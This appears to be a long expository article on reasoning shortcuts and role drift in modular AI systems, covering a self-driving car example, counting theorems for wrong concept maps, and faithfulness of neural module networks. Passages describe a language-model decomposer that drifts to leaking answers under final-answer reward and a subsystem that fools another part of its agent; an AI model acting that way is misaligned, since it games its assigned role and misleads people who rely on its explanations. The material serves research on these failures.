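# When the parts of a fixed plan do not do what their names say

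## Named parts in a fixed plan, and how they can be wrong while the answer is right

Many artificial intelligence systems consist of named components that follow a fixed plan. A designer divides a task into pieces, assigns each piece to a component, and decides the order in which the components run and what each one passes to the next. Training then determines what each component computes. Such a system can consistently give right answers even when one of its components computes something other than what its name describes.

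Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate the problem with a self-driving car. Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks that recognise things in raw data with logical rules for reasoning about them. The car has two learned detectors for its camera images, named "pedestrian" and "red light". If either fires, a rule makes the car stop; otherwise it drives on. Nobody labels the pedestrians or red lights in the training images, and the only feedback is whether stopping was the right decision. After training, the car stops whenever it should, but its red-light detector fires for both pedestrians and red lights. An engineer who looks up why the car stopped for a pedestrian finds "red light" as the reason, even though there was no red light.

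To see why every stop is still correct, suppose that the other detector, the one for pedestrians, never fires at all. Only four situations are possible:

| On the road | "Pedestrian" detector | "Red light" detector | What the car does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | off | off | go | go |
| Red light only | off | on | stop | stop |
| Pedestrian only | off | on | stop | stop |
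| Both | off | on | stop | stop |

The last two columns agree in every row. Several wrong assignments fit the rule, including this one and a swap in which each detector fires for the other's object.

In the second half of the example, the rule changes so that the car may proceed in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the street. The new rule is sensible and the detectors are the same, but the car now drives on when a person is in the road and the pedestrian detector is off.

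### Terms

A *fixed plan* divides a task into named parts and sets their order and connections. A designer chooses the plan, and learning does not change it. In the car example, the plan consists of the two detectors and the rule that joins them. A *part*, or *module*, is a component with a fixed place in the plan and learned behaviour. Its *role* is the function the designer wants it to perform, as expressed in its name, prompt or specification. A part that performs some other function has *wrong contents*. *Role fidelity* is how closely a part's behaviour matches its role.

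Plans of this kind can take forms other than logical rules. A program that answers questions about pictures may have a "find" module that feeds a "count" module. A robot may have a subtask called "leave the room". *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) lists some common pairs in systems that chain several language models together: a retriever that looks up documents and a reader that answers from them; a planner and an executor; and a decomposer that splits a question and a solver that works through the pieces.

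*End-to-end training* trains all the parts together on a signal that scores only the system's final output. A little arithmetic on the car shows how this can leave a part uncorrected. Let *p* and *r* be the probabilities that the two detectors assign to a pedestrian and to a red light. If the system treats the two as independent, the probability that it stops is

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

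Training adjusts each detector according to how much a small change in its output would improve the final decision. The derivative of P(stop) with respect to the pedestrian detector's output *p* is 1 − *r*. Once the red-light detector wrongly gives *r* = 1 for an image with a pedestrian and no red light, this derivative is zero, and the image no longer corrects the pedestrian detector, however wrong that detector may be. The image doesn't correct the red-light detector either, because the decision to stop was right.

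Designers often train systems that act or write text by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and reward. At each step the learner is in some *state*, such as a robot's position in a room, and takes an *action*, such as moving left. A *reward* is a number that measures how well the learner did, and it may come after every step or only at the end. The *policy* is the learner's way of choosing an action in each state, usually with some randomness, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward. The *value* of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from then on if it keeps to its policy, often with distant rewards counting for less. If a robot gets a reward outside the room, the doorway has a high value even though the robot gets no reward in the doorway itself. In a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and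 the policy is the model's probabilities for what comes next.

A *final-answer reward* depends only on whether the last output is correct. Cao and colleagues call it a terminal reward, and other researchers call it an outcome reward. In a chain of two language models, the reward is a single number for the whole chain. If the answer is right, training makes the choices that led to it more likely in both models, whether or not each model kept to its own half of the work.

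### Four faults that look alike

If such a system makes a mistake, or someone suspects a fault inside it, at least four things may be wrong, and they need different repairs.

The plan itself may be bad. If the car's rule has no place for cyclists, even perfect detectors for pedestrians and red lights will not protect them, and the designer has to change the rule. Or a part may make random errors. A detector that misses one red light in fifty because of glare still has the right role, and more images or a better camera should help. Both faults lower final accuracy if the test includes cyclists and glare, so the designer can tell from the score that something is wrong, though perhaps not where.

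A part that never learned its role can still behave consistently. The car's red-light detector fires reliably for anything that is a reason to stop, and the rule turns that signal into correct decisions. Marconato and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut*, in which the intermediate concepts have the wrong meanings but still yield the correct final labels. More training on the same task doesn't push the detector to change, because the decisions are already correct.

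*Role drift* occurs when a part that once filled its role moves away from it over time, either in training or during a long run. It is a particular risk for language models because they can already follow a job description, at least roughly, when their training for the role begins. In one system that Cao and colleagues built, the decomposer was supposed only to break a question into smaller ones for the solver to answer. As training on final answers continued, the decomposer increasingly wrote the answer into the smaller questions, so the solver had little to do but copy it. Their definition of drift is narrower, since it covers only end-to-end training and requires that final accuracy hold steady or improve.

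When a part has drifted from its role, an engineer can compare it with an earlier version that did the job better. Cao and colleagues do this by keeping a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning as a reference. The car's detectors never learned their roles, so they have no such version to compare with, since "red light" did not mean red light in any of them.

A detector that misses every red light at night makes a systematic error, not a random one, but the error still shows up in the number of missed stops. Wrong contents are hard to find when the rest of the plan compensates for them.

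Final accuracy cannot distinguish either kind of wrong contents from success because it depends only on final outputs. Two systems with the same outputs get the same score, whatever happens in between. Fresh test data can expose a model that has memorised its training data, but they would not expose this fault. Fresh images from the same roads would all fall into one of the four rows of the table, and the car would pass again. Marconato and colleagues warn that accuracy in training, and possibly in testing too, does not reveal reasoning shortcuts. Checking the answers more strictly does not help either. Cao and colleagues point out that drift persists even where a program can verify each answer beyond doubt, because the program checks the answer and not which module produced it. In their experiments, accuracy rose while the modules drifted from their roles, so an improving score is poor evidence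 that the modules do what their names say.

When a part does not do what its name says, the designer can't rely on reusing it in a new task, as with the emergency rule. The system's explanations for its decisions may also be false, and an engineer who has to trace a fault, or prove that the car always stops for pedestrians, ends up checking a detector that responds to something else. People disagree about whether avoiding these problems is worth a loss in accuracy, and the answer depends a good deal on what the system is for.

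### McDermott on names

Long before these systems existed, McDermott (1976) suspected that names can mislead the people who choose them. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, he mocked several bad habits of his own field, including the "wishful mnemonic". Jocelyn Ireson-Paine explains this as an identifier that describes what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's example of a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. McDermott says that this researcher is begging the question "until proven innocent", and that he misleads himself most of all. He suggests calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether the researcher can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

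The advice works quite well on the car, whose detectors we can rename G0034 and G0035. A perfect record of stops then shows that at least one of them fires whenever there is a reason to stop, and that neither fires otherwise. Nothing in the record connects G0034 with traffic lights, since that connection came entirely from its original name.

McDermott was writing about hand-written programs, whose code a sceptic could at least read. A learned part is named before it has any contents, and afterwards there is no readable code to compare with the name. Marconato and colleagues suggest that experience with hand-written programs itself leads to misplaced trust. A programmer writing a logic program to add two digits might set up ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. The names fit because the programmer uses the symbols that way. A network that learns the same task from sums alone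 may use the first ten symbols for the right digit and the other ten for the left. Every total is still correct, because the order of the digits doesn't affect their sum.

Mitchell extends the complaint from programs to tests. Researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, such as reading comprehension, but a model can score well on many of them by exploiting statistical regularities, without having the skill. Anyone checking whether a part fills its role should therefore be as suspicious of a test named "faithfulness" as of a module named "find".

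McDermott also criticised the assumption that a program would work well if only its modules could communicate in natural language. Thirty-three years after the essay, Ireson-Paine suspected that far fewer people still made this mistake. But chains of language models now do pass plain English from part to part, and the decomposer that puts answers into its questions does so in readable sentences.

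### Subsystem alignment

The second source of the worry is about aims. In *Embedded Agency*, first published as a series of posts in 2018, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on and is itself made of parts. One chapter, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers "subsystem alignment", which means ensuring that an agent's subsystems do not work against each other or pursue goals that nobody intended.

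Demski and Garrabrant's first illustration is a deliberately crude agent with two halves. One half forms beliefs and wants them to be accurate, while the other acts and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting half becomes much more capable than the believing half, it may find it easier to fool the believing half than to do well. Demski and Garrabrant admit that treating the halves as separate agents with their own goals is not particularly realistic, but the question they draw from such cases does not depend on it. They want to know how one can ask a subsystem to do X, rather than to convince the wider system that it is doing X, without giving it the whole system's entire goal.

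They see three reasons why an agent might come to have parts that pull against each other. The first is that a large problem may need subgoals, but an agent that builds houses should not create a sub-agent whose only goal is to build stairs. The second is that a subsystem cannot easily keep track of the whole goal, so it works towards a stand-in, which can differ from it. The third is that when designers do not know how to write a component, they search a large space of candidates for one that performs well, and what they find may be optimising for something else.

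They are fairly hopeful on the first two counts, and write that the problem might not be that difficult for subsystems that humans design entirely. A fixed plan with learned parts falls between their cases, because people design the full division of labour but leave the contents of each part to search. Their hopeful remark therefore applies to the plan but not to the contents of its parts.

The car also shows that a part can have the wrong contents without any conflict of aims. Its detectors have no aims of their own, and together they fully serve the goal of stopping correctly. Similarly, the decomposer that gives away the answer serves the goal of the whole system and fails only at its own role. Serving the system's goal and keeping to a role are therefore different requirements, and they can conflict. Demski and Garrabrant come close to this point when they discuss the stairs. They want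 the stair-builder to care about stairs only in the context of houses, but without this putting a second house-builder inside the first. A decomposer that solves the whole question before passing it on is very nearly that second house-builder.

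## Before training, counting the wrong contents that fit the plan

Before training anything, a designer can often work out how many wrong solutions a plan allows. In the car example, 27 ways of assigning meanings to the two detectors give the right decision in every situation, but 26 of them are wrong. The designer can use the same arithmetic to see how that number changes after adding a task, labeling some of the images or limiting each detector's input.

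### Extractors, rules and shortcuts

The arithmetic applies to neuro-symbolic systems with two stages. A learned *extractor* turns an input *x*, such as a camera image, into a combination *c* of values for the named concepts. A fixed, correct rule β, supplied by the designer, then turns *c* into a label *y*, such as "stop". The training data pair each input with its correct label but don't include the input's true combination *g*.

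DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems of this kind, computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to it:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*c* | *x*), summed over every *c* with β(*c*) = *y*.

Training raises this sum for the correct label, and any combination in the sum will do.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) counts an extractor with wrong concepts as a reasoning shortcut only if it fits the training labels as well as any extractor can. Better training or more examples could in principle correct extractors with wrong concepts that fit the labels less well.

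### The counting theorem

To count shortcuts, we can ignore the network and look only at what it does to the concepts. Let α be the map that takes each true combination *g* to the combination the extractor reports. A correct extractor has α(*g*) = *g* throughout. The labels come out right whenever

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* that occurs in the data.

Theorem 2 of the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues says that the number of optimal maps is

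N = Σ 1{β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the data}, summed over all maps α that the extractor can represent.

The term in braces is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails, so the sum counts the maps that pass. One of them is the correct map, and the other N − 1 are shortcuts.

The theorem rests on several assumptions. Each input must determine its true concepts exactly, regardless of handwriting or weather, which excludes scenes where a parked van hides a pedestrian. The rule must give exactly one label for each combination of concepts. The designer's list of concepts must match the true list. The theorem also describes only the best possible fit to unlimited data and does not cover how training reaches that fit.

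The count also includes only maps that give one definite answer for each combination. An extractor can instead give probabilities, such as reporting a red light with certainty and a pedestrian with probability one half whenever a pedestrian is present. The car still stops every time. For systems like DeepProbLog, Marconato and colleagues prove that any mixture of optimal maps is also optimal, if the extractor can express it. Under the assumptions above, every optimal extractor is such a mixture. If the count is 1, the correct map is the only optimal one, so a perfect fit to the labels guarantees the right concepts.

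If the extractor can represent any map, we can count the maps that preserve the labels without listing them. Each true combination in the data can map to any combination with the same label, and these choices are independent, so we multiply the number of options for each. When all combinations occur in the data, a label that *n* combinations share contributes a factor of *n*ⁿ.

### Two bits and a car

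The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The combinations 00 and 11 therefore share the label 0, and 01 and 10 share the label 1. Each combination has two permitted destinations, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible maps, of which 15 are wrong. One wrong map sends both matching pairs to 00 and both differing pairs to 01.

Now suppose that a single extractor reads each bit separately and applies the same rule to both. It has only four possible behaviours: copy the bit, flip it, always report 0 or always report 1. The two constant behaviours make every XOR 0, which is wrong for 01. Copying and flipping both work, so the count is 2, including one wrong map, flipping.

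If the rule is the sum of the bits, only 00 gives 0 and only 11 gives 2. The combinations 01 and 10 both give 1, so each can be read as itself or as the other, and the count is 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. With one shared extractor, the count falls to 1, because 00 must give 0, which forces the extractor to read 0 as 0, and 11 must give 2, which forces it to read 1 as 1.

| Rule | Optimal maps, any extractor | Optimal maps, one shared extractor |
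|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 16 (15 wrong) | 2 (1 wrong) |
| Sum of two bits | 4 (3 wrong) | 1 (none wrong) |

For the car, only an empty road leads to "go", so the extractor must report it correctly. A red light alone, a pedestrian alone, and both together all lead to "stop", so the extractor can report each of these three situations as any of the three without changing what the car does. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which 26 are wrong. The wrong maps include the fault from the previous section, where all three situations became "red light only", and the swap of pedestrians and red lights.

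### Four causes, and what changes the count

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rule, the coverage of the data, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor, all of which affect the formula.

The rule matters most directly, because shortcuts need several combinations with the same label. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues compare the car's rule, "C₁ or C₂", with 2C₁ + C₂. The second formula gives each of the four combinations a different label (0, 1, 2 or 3), so each combination can map only to itself and there are no shortcuts.

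A designer can rarely replace the rule of the road with a more informative one, but can add a second task that uses the same concepts. Training on several tasks together is equivalent to training on one task whose rule combines all of theirs. Suppose the car also learns to stop only for pedestrians in an emergency, and a separate signal tells it when there is one. The data cover all four road situations under both rules. A red light alone now means "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency, and no other situation has that pair of labels. A pedestrian alone and a pedestrian with a red light both mean "stop" under both rules, so the detectors can still confuse these two situations. This leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 maps that fit the data, three of them wrong. In those three, the pedestrian detector is always right, and the red-light detector errs only when a pedestrian is present, when neither rule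 depends on the light.

The extra task has to be chosen carefully. In an example from the overview, the training data contain only two sums of handwritten digits, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and one extractor reads all the digits. There are ten ways to split 9 between two digits and six ways to split 5, so 60 maps fit. Adding the products, 20 and 6, leaves four maps, not one as Marconato and colleagues write, because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. A third label that records whether the first digit is larger than the second rules out these swaps and leaves only the intended map.

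More data can lower the count, just as more tasks can. If the training set also contains 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, the first sum determines how 5 is read, and the other sums then determine 4, 3 and 2. Missing data can raise the count. If the car never meets a pedestrian and a red light together in training, that situation can map to any of the four combinations, and the count rises from 27 to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. In nine of those maps, the car drives on when it later meets both.

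In one of the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained models on 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. A model could then swap even digits for odd ones and still get every sum right. They scored both the sums and the digits by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes missed cases and false alarms. Two of the three systems scored above 98 on the sums, but all three scored below 1 on the digits.

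The training objective determines which maps count as optimal, and concept labels add a direct penalty for wrong concepts. If someone labels pedestrians in images of all four situations, the car's count falls to 4. The emergency task gave the same count because the correct decision in an emergency is itself a label for pedestrians. If someone labels both concepts, but only in images with a pedestrian and no red light, the concepts for that situation are fixed and the count is 9. Guaranteeing a count of 1 for an unrestricted extractor may require labels for every combination, because the extractor can fit the labelled combinations and get the others wrong.

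The objective can also require the system to reconstruct its input from the concepts and a separate record of details such as handwriting style. Two different situations then cannot have the same report. The car's three reasons to stop must map to three different combinations, which is possible in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. Reconstruction removes the map in which everything became "red light only", but it leaves the swap. The result also depends on the network keeping concepts and style apart, which may be hard to achieve for street scenes.

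The architecture determines which maps are possible. If each of the car's detectors sees only its own kind of object, the count is 1. The car must not stop on an empty road, so each detector has to stay off when its object is absent. When there is only a pedestrian, the red-light detector is therefore off, and the pedestrian detector has to fire for the car to stop. By the same argument, the red-light detector has to fire when there is only a red light.

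| What training requires of the car | Optimal maps | Wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Stop rule, with one situation missing from the data | 36 | 35 |
| Stop rule, all four situations | 27 | 26 |
| Both concepts labelled, pedestrian-only images | 9 | 8 |
| Reconstruction of the input | 6 | 5 |
| Emergency task, or pedestrian labels in all situations | 4 | 3 |
| Emergency task and reconstruction | 2 | 1 |
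| Each detector sees only its own object | 1 | 0 |

*The rows below the second all include the stop rule and all four situations.*

The gain in the last row is harder to get than it looks, because a camera image shows all the objects together. To show each detector only its own object, someone has to draw boxes around the objects or use another network to find them, and that network makes its own mistakes.

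It is natural to process digits and bits separately, and doing so has a large effect in experiments. Marconato and colleagues trained three systems (DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks) on the XOR of three bits and on sums of two digits, with every combination present. They kept training new models until they had 30 with a near-perfect fit in each setting. Without this separation, all of these models learned shortcuts on XOR, and between 82.9% and 100% did on addition. No model learned shortcuts on either task when the extractors processed each bit or digit separately.

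For the XOR of three bits, each label fits four of the eight bit combinations, so an unrestricted extractor has 4⁸ = 65,536 maps that fit. If all three bits share one extractor, only the correct map fits, because flipping all three bits would reverse the XOR. For sums of two decimal digits, an unrestricted extractor has more than 10⁷⁸ optimal maps, while a shared one has only one.

### When label accuracy limits concept error

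The count covers only perfect fits, but real systems make some mistakes. Yang and colleagues (2024) show that a low error on labels does not, in general, imply a low error on concepts. Marconato and colleagues review these results in their overview.

Yang and colleagues start from the *knowledge complexity* of a rule, the average number of combinations that a label rules out. In the car, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one. If half the training images have each label, the knowledge complexity is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The largest useful value is one less than the number of combinations, here 3, and at that value every label identifies its combination. They prove that whenever the value is lower and the extractor is unrestricted, some extractor has zero error on the labels and unbounded error on the concepts.

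The error can be "unbounded" because Yang and colleagues measure it by the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the extractor gives to the true concept. If the car's extractor is nearly certain that a pedestrian is a red light, P is close to zero and −log P can be arbitrarily large. The share of images with wrong concepts still cannot exceed 100%. But the theorem does rule out any general guarantee about concepts from labels alone.

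Knowledge complexity also does not depend on architecture. For the sum of two bits, with all combinations equally common, it is 2.5, below the maximum of 3, even though a shared extractor has no shortcuts on this task.

Wang and colleagues (2023), again according to the overview, cover this case. They assume that the input consists of *k* independent pieces, such as digits, and that the same extractor reads each one. They call a rule *k-unambiguous* if *k* copies of one value always give a different label from *k* copies of another. The sum of two bits passes because 00 gives 0 and 11 gives 2. XOR of two bits fails because 00 and 11 both give 0, but XOR of three bits passes because 000 gives 0 and 111 gives 1.

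If the rule is *k*-unambiguous, the concept error is at most of the order of the label error raised to the power 1/*k*, as the label error goes to zero. If the extractor misreads a 4 as a 7 with probability ε, for example, it misreads an input of *k* fours as *k* sevens with probability ε^*k*, and this produces a wrong label because the rule gives the two inputs different labels. Ignoring constants, a label error of one in ten thousand therefore limits the concept error to roughly 1% when *k* is 2, but only to roughly 10% when *k* is 4. The number of training examples that the guarantee requires also grows quickly with *k*. If the rule is ambiguous, every label can be right even when the extractor gets every concept wrong.

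### Checking for a unique solution

Often a designer only wants to know whether any wrong map exists. He and Li (2025) turn a learning task into a constraint satisfaction problem. The unknowns are the meanings of the concepts, and each training example constrains them. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, He and Li prove that the task is learnable if and only if this problem has a single solution. If it has several, a learner cannot identify the true one even with unlimited data, and the remaining concept error depends on how much the solutions differ.

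Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use the same framing and ask how hard the check is. In one of their examples, an extractor must assign the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four symbols, using each value once. The only other constraints are that the first and last symbols add up to 3 and so do the middle two. Eight assignments fit. Fixing the second symbol as 1 leaves two of them. (The paper's introduction gives four, but the worked case in the appendix gives two.) Fixing the first symbol as well leaves only the intended assignment, so two well-chosen labels are enough.

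Takemura and colleagues show that a solution can be unique only if exchanging any two of its values breaks the constraints, but that passing this quick test does not guarantee uniqueness. Suppose each of three symbols must be one more than the symbol before it, with 0 following 2. The sequences 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1 all fit, but no exchange of two values turns one into another, so a designer who checked only for exchanges would miss two wrong solutions.

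Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether the intended map is the only solution is coNP-complete, so there is probably no quick test that always works. Finding one wrong map that fits is enough to show that the intended map is not the only solution, but nobody knows an efficient method that can always show that no such map exists. Counting the wrong maps is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and finding the smallest set of concept labels that removes them all is also hard.

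These are worst cases, and ordinary tasks can be much easier. The authors' program searches for alternative maps with a standard logic solver, and it took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks, the largest with 21 concepts. It stopped counting at 10,000 maps and reached that limit on both driving benchmarks, but those two searches used only a handful of invented examples as constraints. A full training set can only remove maps from the list, so a count of zero would have ruled out alternatives, but a large count doesn't show that any would remain with the full set.

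Two arithmetic benchmarks had no wrong maps once each value had to have a different meaning. This is reassuring only if something in training enforces that requirement. Nothing enforces it in the car, whose red-light detector merges three situations into one.

Takemura and colleagues also study which wrong maps are only relabellings of each other, but designers should be careful with this part of the method. Xu (2026) points out in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that the definition applies the same relabelling to every concept, which makes no sense if some concepts are colours and others are shapes. When Xu made one such benchmark fit the definition by padding every concept to the same number of values, relabelling appeared to leave 90.91% of the pairs of solutions unexplained. Allowing a separate relabelling for each concept reduced that figure to zero.

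### What training picks

Reducing the number of wrong maps from thousands to a few dozen does not guarantee that the right map becomes likely. On the task with all-even and all-odd pairs, Takemura and colleagues find just 35 wrong maps, compared with 10⁷⁸ for unrestricted addition. Yet in the 2023 experiments on a task of this design, the digits were almost always wrong.

Models can also fail to learn shortcuts that are available to them. Xu trained models on arithmetic with handwritten digits, ten times for each task, and looked for cases where the answer was right but the digits were wrong. In all 94 such cases, the product of the digits was zero. Once a model reads one digit as 0, it can misread the other without changing the product. Twelve other answers also allowed shortcuts in theory, and the architecture could express them, but none occurred. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took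 the role of 0, the shortcuts all moved from 0 to 7. The rule thus predicted where errors could occur, but not which of the possible errors the models would make.

### Where counting stops being practical

Two yes-or-no concepts allow 256 possible maps, three allow almost 17 million, and 21 allow a number with more than 13 million digits. If the extractor is unrestricted, one can count the maps by multiplying choices instead of listing every map, but a restricted architecture makes the choices depend on one another. The program countrss, which Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024, converts the problem into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. According to Marconato and colleagues, the program works only if the extractor processes the concepts separately, since otherwise the formula becomes far too large.

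A more basic difficulty is that the designer has to know what the true concepts are and which combinations occur in the data. This is easy for simulated roads, but for recorded traffic someone has to annotate at least a sample of the images, the work that training on labels was meant to avoid. The designer's list may also omit something that matters, such as cyclists. Marconato and colleagues say that the case where the learned and true concepts come from different lists is unexplored.

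Counting also works for some tasks that unfold over time. The overview describes work by Umili and colleagues (2024) on an agent that must fetch a pickaxe and a gem before it reaches a door. The task doesn't fix which item comes first, so the agent can confuse the two and still earn the full reward. Umili and colleagues found a way to list these confusions, or shortcuts, over a thousand times faster than by brute force, and they found a great many in tasks of this kind. The method relies on an explicit description of the task as a set of states and transitions.

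Many systems have no such description. The modules of an image network may pass each other heatmaps or long lists of real numbers, so there is no finite set of maps to sum over. Takemura and colleagues leave systems without explicit constraints out of their analysis. If the stage after the extractor is also learned, there is no fixed β to test the maps against. Wrong concepts can then combine with a wrong rule to give right answers. According to the overview, such joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones.

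A pipeline of language models has all these difficulties at once. In Cao and colleagues' system, the decomposer can send the solver any text, and how the solver turns that text into an answer changes during training. The designer has to wait until the system is trained and then test its parts, for instance by comparing several separately trained versions.

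## Choosing the capacity and supervision of each part in module networks

A *neural module network*, which Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, answers a question by running a short program in which each step is a small neural network. For "How many black dogs are there?", the program is count(filter[black](find[dogs])). It runs from the inside out, so "find" should first mark every dog in the picture, "filter" should then keep only the black ones, and "count" should return their number. The designer chooses the set of modules, and a person or a learned *parser* writes a program for each question. In the simplest case, the modules are trained end to end on the final answers.

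In a module network, the designer decides which modules exist, how powerful each one is, what input it receives, and whether it gets its own labels, but can't count the wrong solutions in advance, as with the car.

Suppose a picture contains three dogs, two of them black, and a program must count the black ones. If "find" marks only the black dogs, "filter" keeps both and "count" correctly returns 2, even though "find" has already done the filtering. The fault causes an error when the program checks the sentence "All the dogs are black" by comparing the number of dogs with the number of black dogs. Both counts are 2, so the program wrongly returns "true".

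Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, found that varied questions aren't enough to keep the two roles apart. In one example, with the same sentence and two dogs, one of them not black, their basic network correctly answered "false" even though "find" had missed a dog. They attributed the miss to "find" and "filter" having merged. Counting the marked dogs would presumably have given "true", so the right answer probably came from elsewhere in the network.

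### How roles merge

A powerful module later in the program may keep earlier modules from doing what their names say. In the image networks of Subramanian and colleagues, an object detector first proposes 36 boxes per image that may contain objects, and "find" and "filter" give each box a probability. The most flexible counting module, Layer-count, receives these probabilities together with visual features of the boxes' contents. It can therefore learn to recognise the objects it has to count, such as black dogs, by itself, and the earlier modules then get little useful feedback. In one case, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but "count" still returned the correct number, three.

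At the other extreme, Sum-count only adds up the probabilities. It has no parameters to adjust, so if the total is too low, training pushes the probabilities up. But twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object that isn't there, and two overlapping boxes around one dog count as two dogs. Graph-count is a compromise that uses fewer than 300 learned parameters to discount overlapping and improbable boxes, and it has no access to the visual features.

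A module can also take on another module's role because of the input it receives. Modern language encoders represent each word together with its context, so in "red car" the representation of "car" may also carry "red". The module find[car] can then select only red cars, which makes filter[red] redundant. In one picture, find[llamas] marked none of the llamas, presumably because the sentence also contained the word "eating" and none of them was eating. When Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the other words, the module found the llamas.

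*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021), a review of systems that answer questions about images, explains that context has benefits too. The original networks had a separate module for each concept, so find[wolf] could learn nothing from find[dog]. A later design used one "find" module for everything and gave it a weighted summary of the question's words, so what it learned about dogs could help it with wolves. But the same summary might let relate[left] pick out objects that are both red and to the left.

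A missing module can have a similar effect. To find the longest touchdown in a football report, the program find-max-num(find[touchdown]) first marks all the touchdowns and then picks the longest. Without find-max-num, only find[touchdown] is left, and training on answers pushes that module to mark only the longest touchdown.

Designers sometimes add a module that bypasses the plan, such as Subramanian and colleagues' extract-answer, which predicts the answer directly from the text. This module helps with questions the other modules can't express. But whenever the parser chooses it, the other modules get no training on that question, and the text encoder learns to do the reasoning internally.

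### Measuring each module on images

*Module-wise faithfulness* measures how closely each module's output matches what a person would expect from its name. For images, Subramanian and colleagues used NLVR2, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs. Experts drew the correct boxes for each module's output on 536 examples. The networks received correct programs in both training and testing, so parser errors could not cause bad outputs.

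A module gets credit for a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5 and the box's *intersection over union* with an expert's box is also above 0.5. Intersection over union is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The final score is an F1 between 0 and 1. Even a perfect module could reach only 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

| Network | Accuracy of answers | Faithfulness, all modules | Faithfulness, "find" only |
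|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph-count, other words blanked out | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Graph-count, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Graph-count, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

A comparable model without modules scored 71.7%. The Layer-count network nearly matched that score, but most of the steps in its apparent explanations were wrong. Graph-count was 1.6 points less accurate but had a much better faithfulness score.

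Pretraining improved the score further without lowering accuracy. For pretraining, Subramanian and colleagues took simple questions from another dataset, such as "Are there any red cars?", and used that dataset's object labels to teach "find" and "filter" directly which boxes to mark. The network with the highest score used both pretraining and blanked-out words. It was 2.5 points less accurate than the Layer-count network, and its score was still only about half the ceiling.

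The size of the improvement also depends on the averaging method. The table averages scores over examples. If every module call counts equally instead, the Layer-count network scores 0.39 and the best network 0.55, a gap less than half as large as in the table. The best network still comes out ahead under all four scoring methods that Subramanian and colleagues tried.

A low score doesn't always mean that a module has the wrong role, either. In the error analysis, find[dogs] averaged 0.71, but the score for safety pins was 0.05. Safety pins are rare in the data, so a module with the right role may still fail to recognise them. A designer who sees only the average can't distinguish this failure from a merged role, so it helps to check common objects first.

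### Supervising modules that read text

For text, Subramanian and colleagues used DROP, a dataset of questions that often require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. They labelled the correct intermediate outputs for 215 questions. The text network had a learned parser, trained with example programs for 4,000 questions. The researchers gave the network correct programs only when they scored its faithfulness.

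Each text module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. The score adds −log *p* for each phrase the module should have marked, where *p* is the probability it put on that phrase, so lower is better. A module that puts half its probability on the one correct phrase scores about 0.7. If there are three correct phrases, the best possible score is 3 × log 3, or about 3.3, because the module must divide its probability among them. The scores are therefore useful for comparing networks on the same questions, but the best possible score isn't always zero.

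When the model was trained only on answers and example programs, the average error was 11.2. Subramanian and colleagues then added labels, extracted with heuristics, for the modules that find numbers and dates. The error fell to 6.5, and the score for final answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Modules without labels of their own also improved, with the error falling from 13.7 to 7.6 for "find" and from 16.9 to 10.7 for "filter". On this task, better role fidelity did not reduce performance.

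In networks trained without example programs, removing extract-answer cut the error from 9.5 to 6.9 but also lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

The evidence on missing modules is less clear. A network without the sorting and comparison modules had an error of 8.4, which Subramanian and colleagues describe as a deterioration. It is one compared with the supervised network's 6.5, but the unsupervised network with all its modules had a higher error, 11.2. The touchdown example shows how the fault can arise, but these figures don't show how much harm it does on average.

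### Do faithful modules generalise better?

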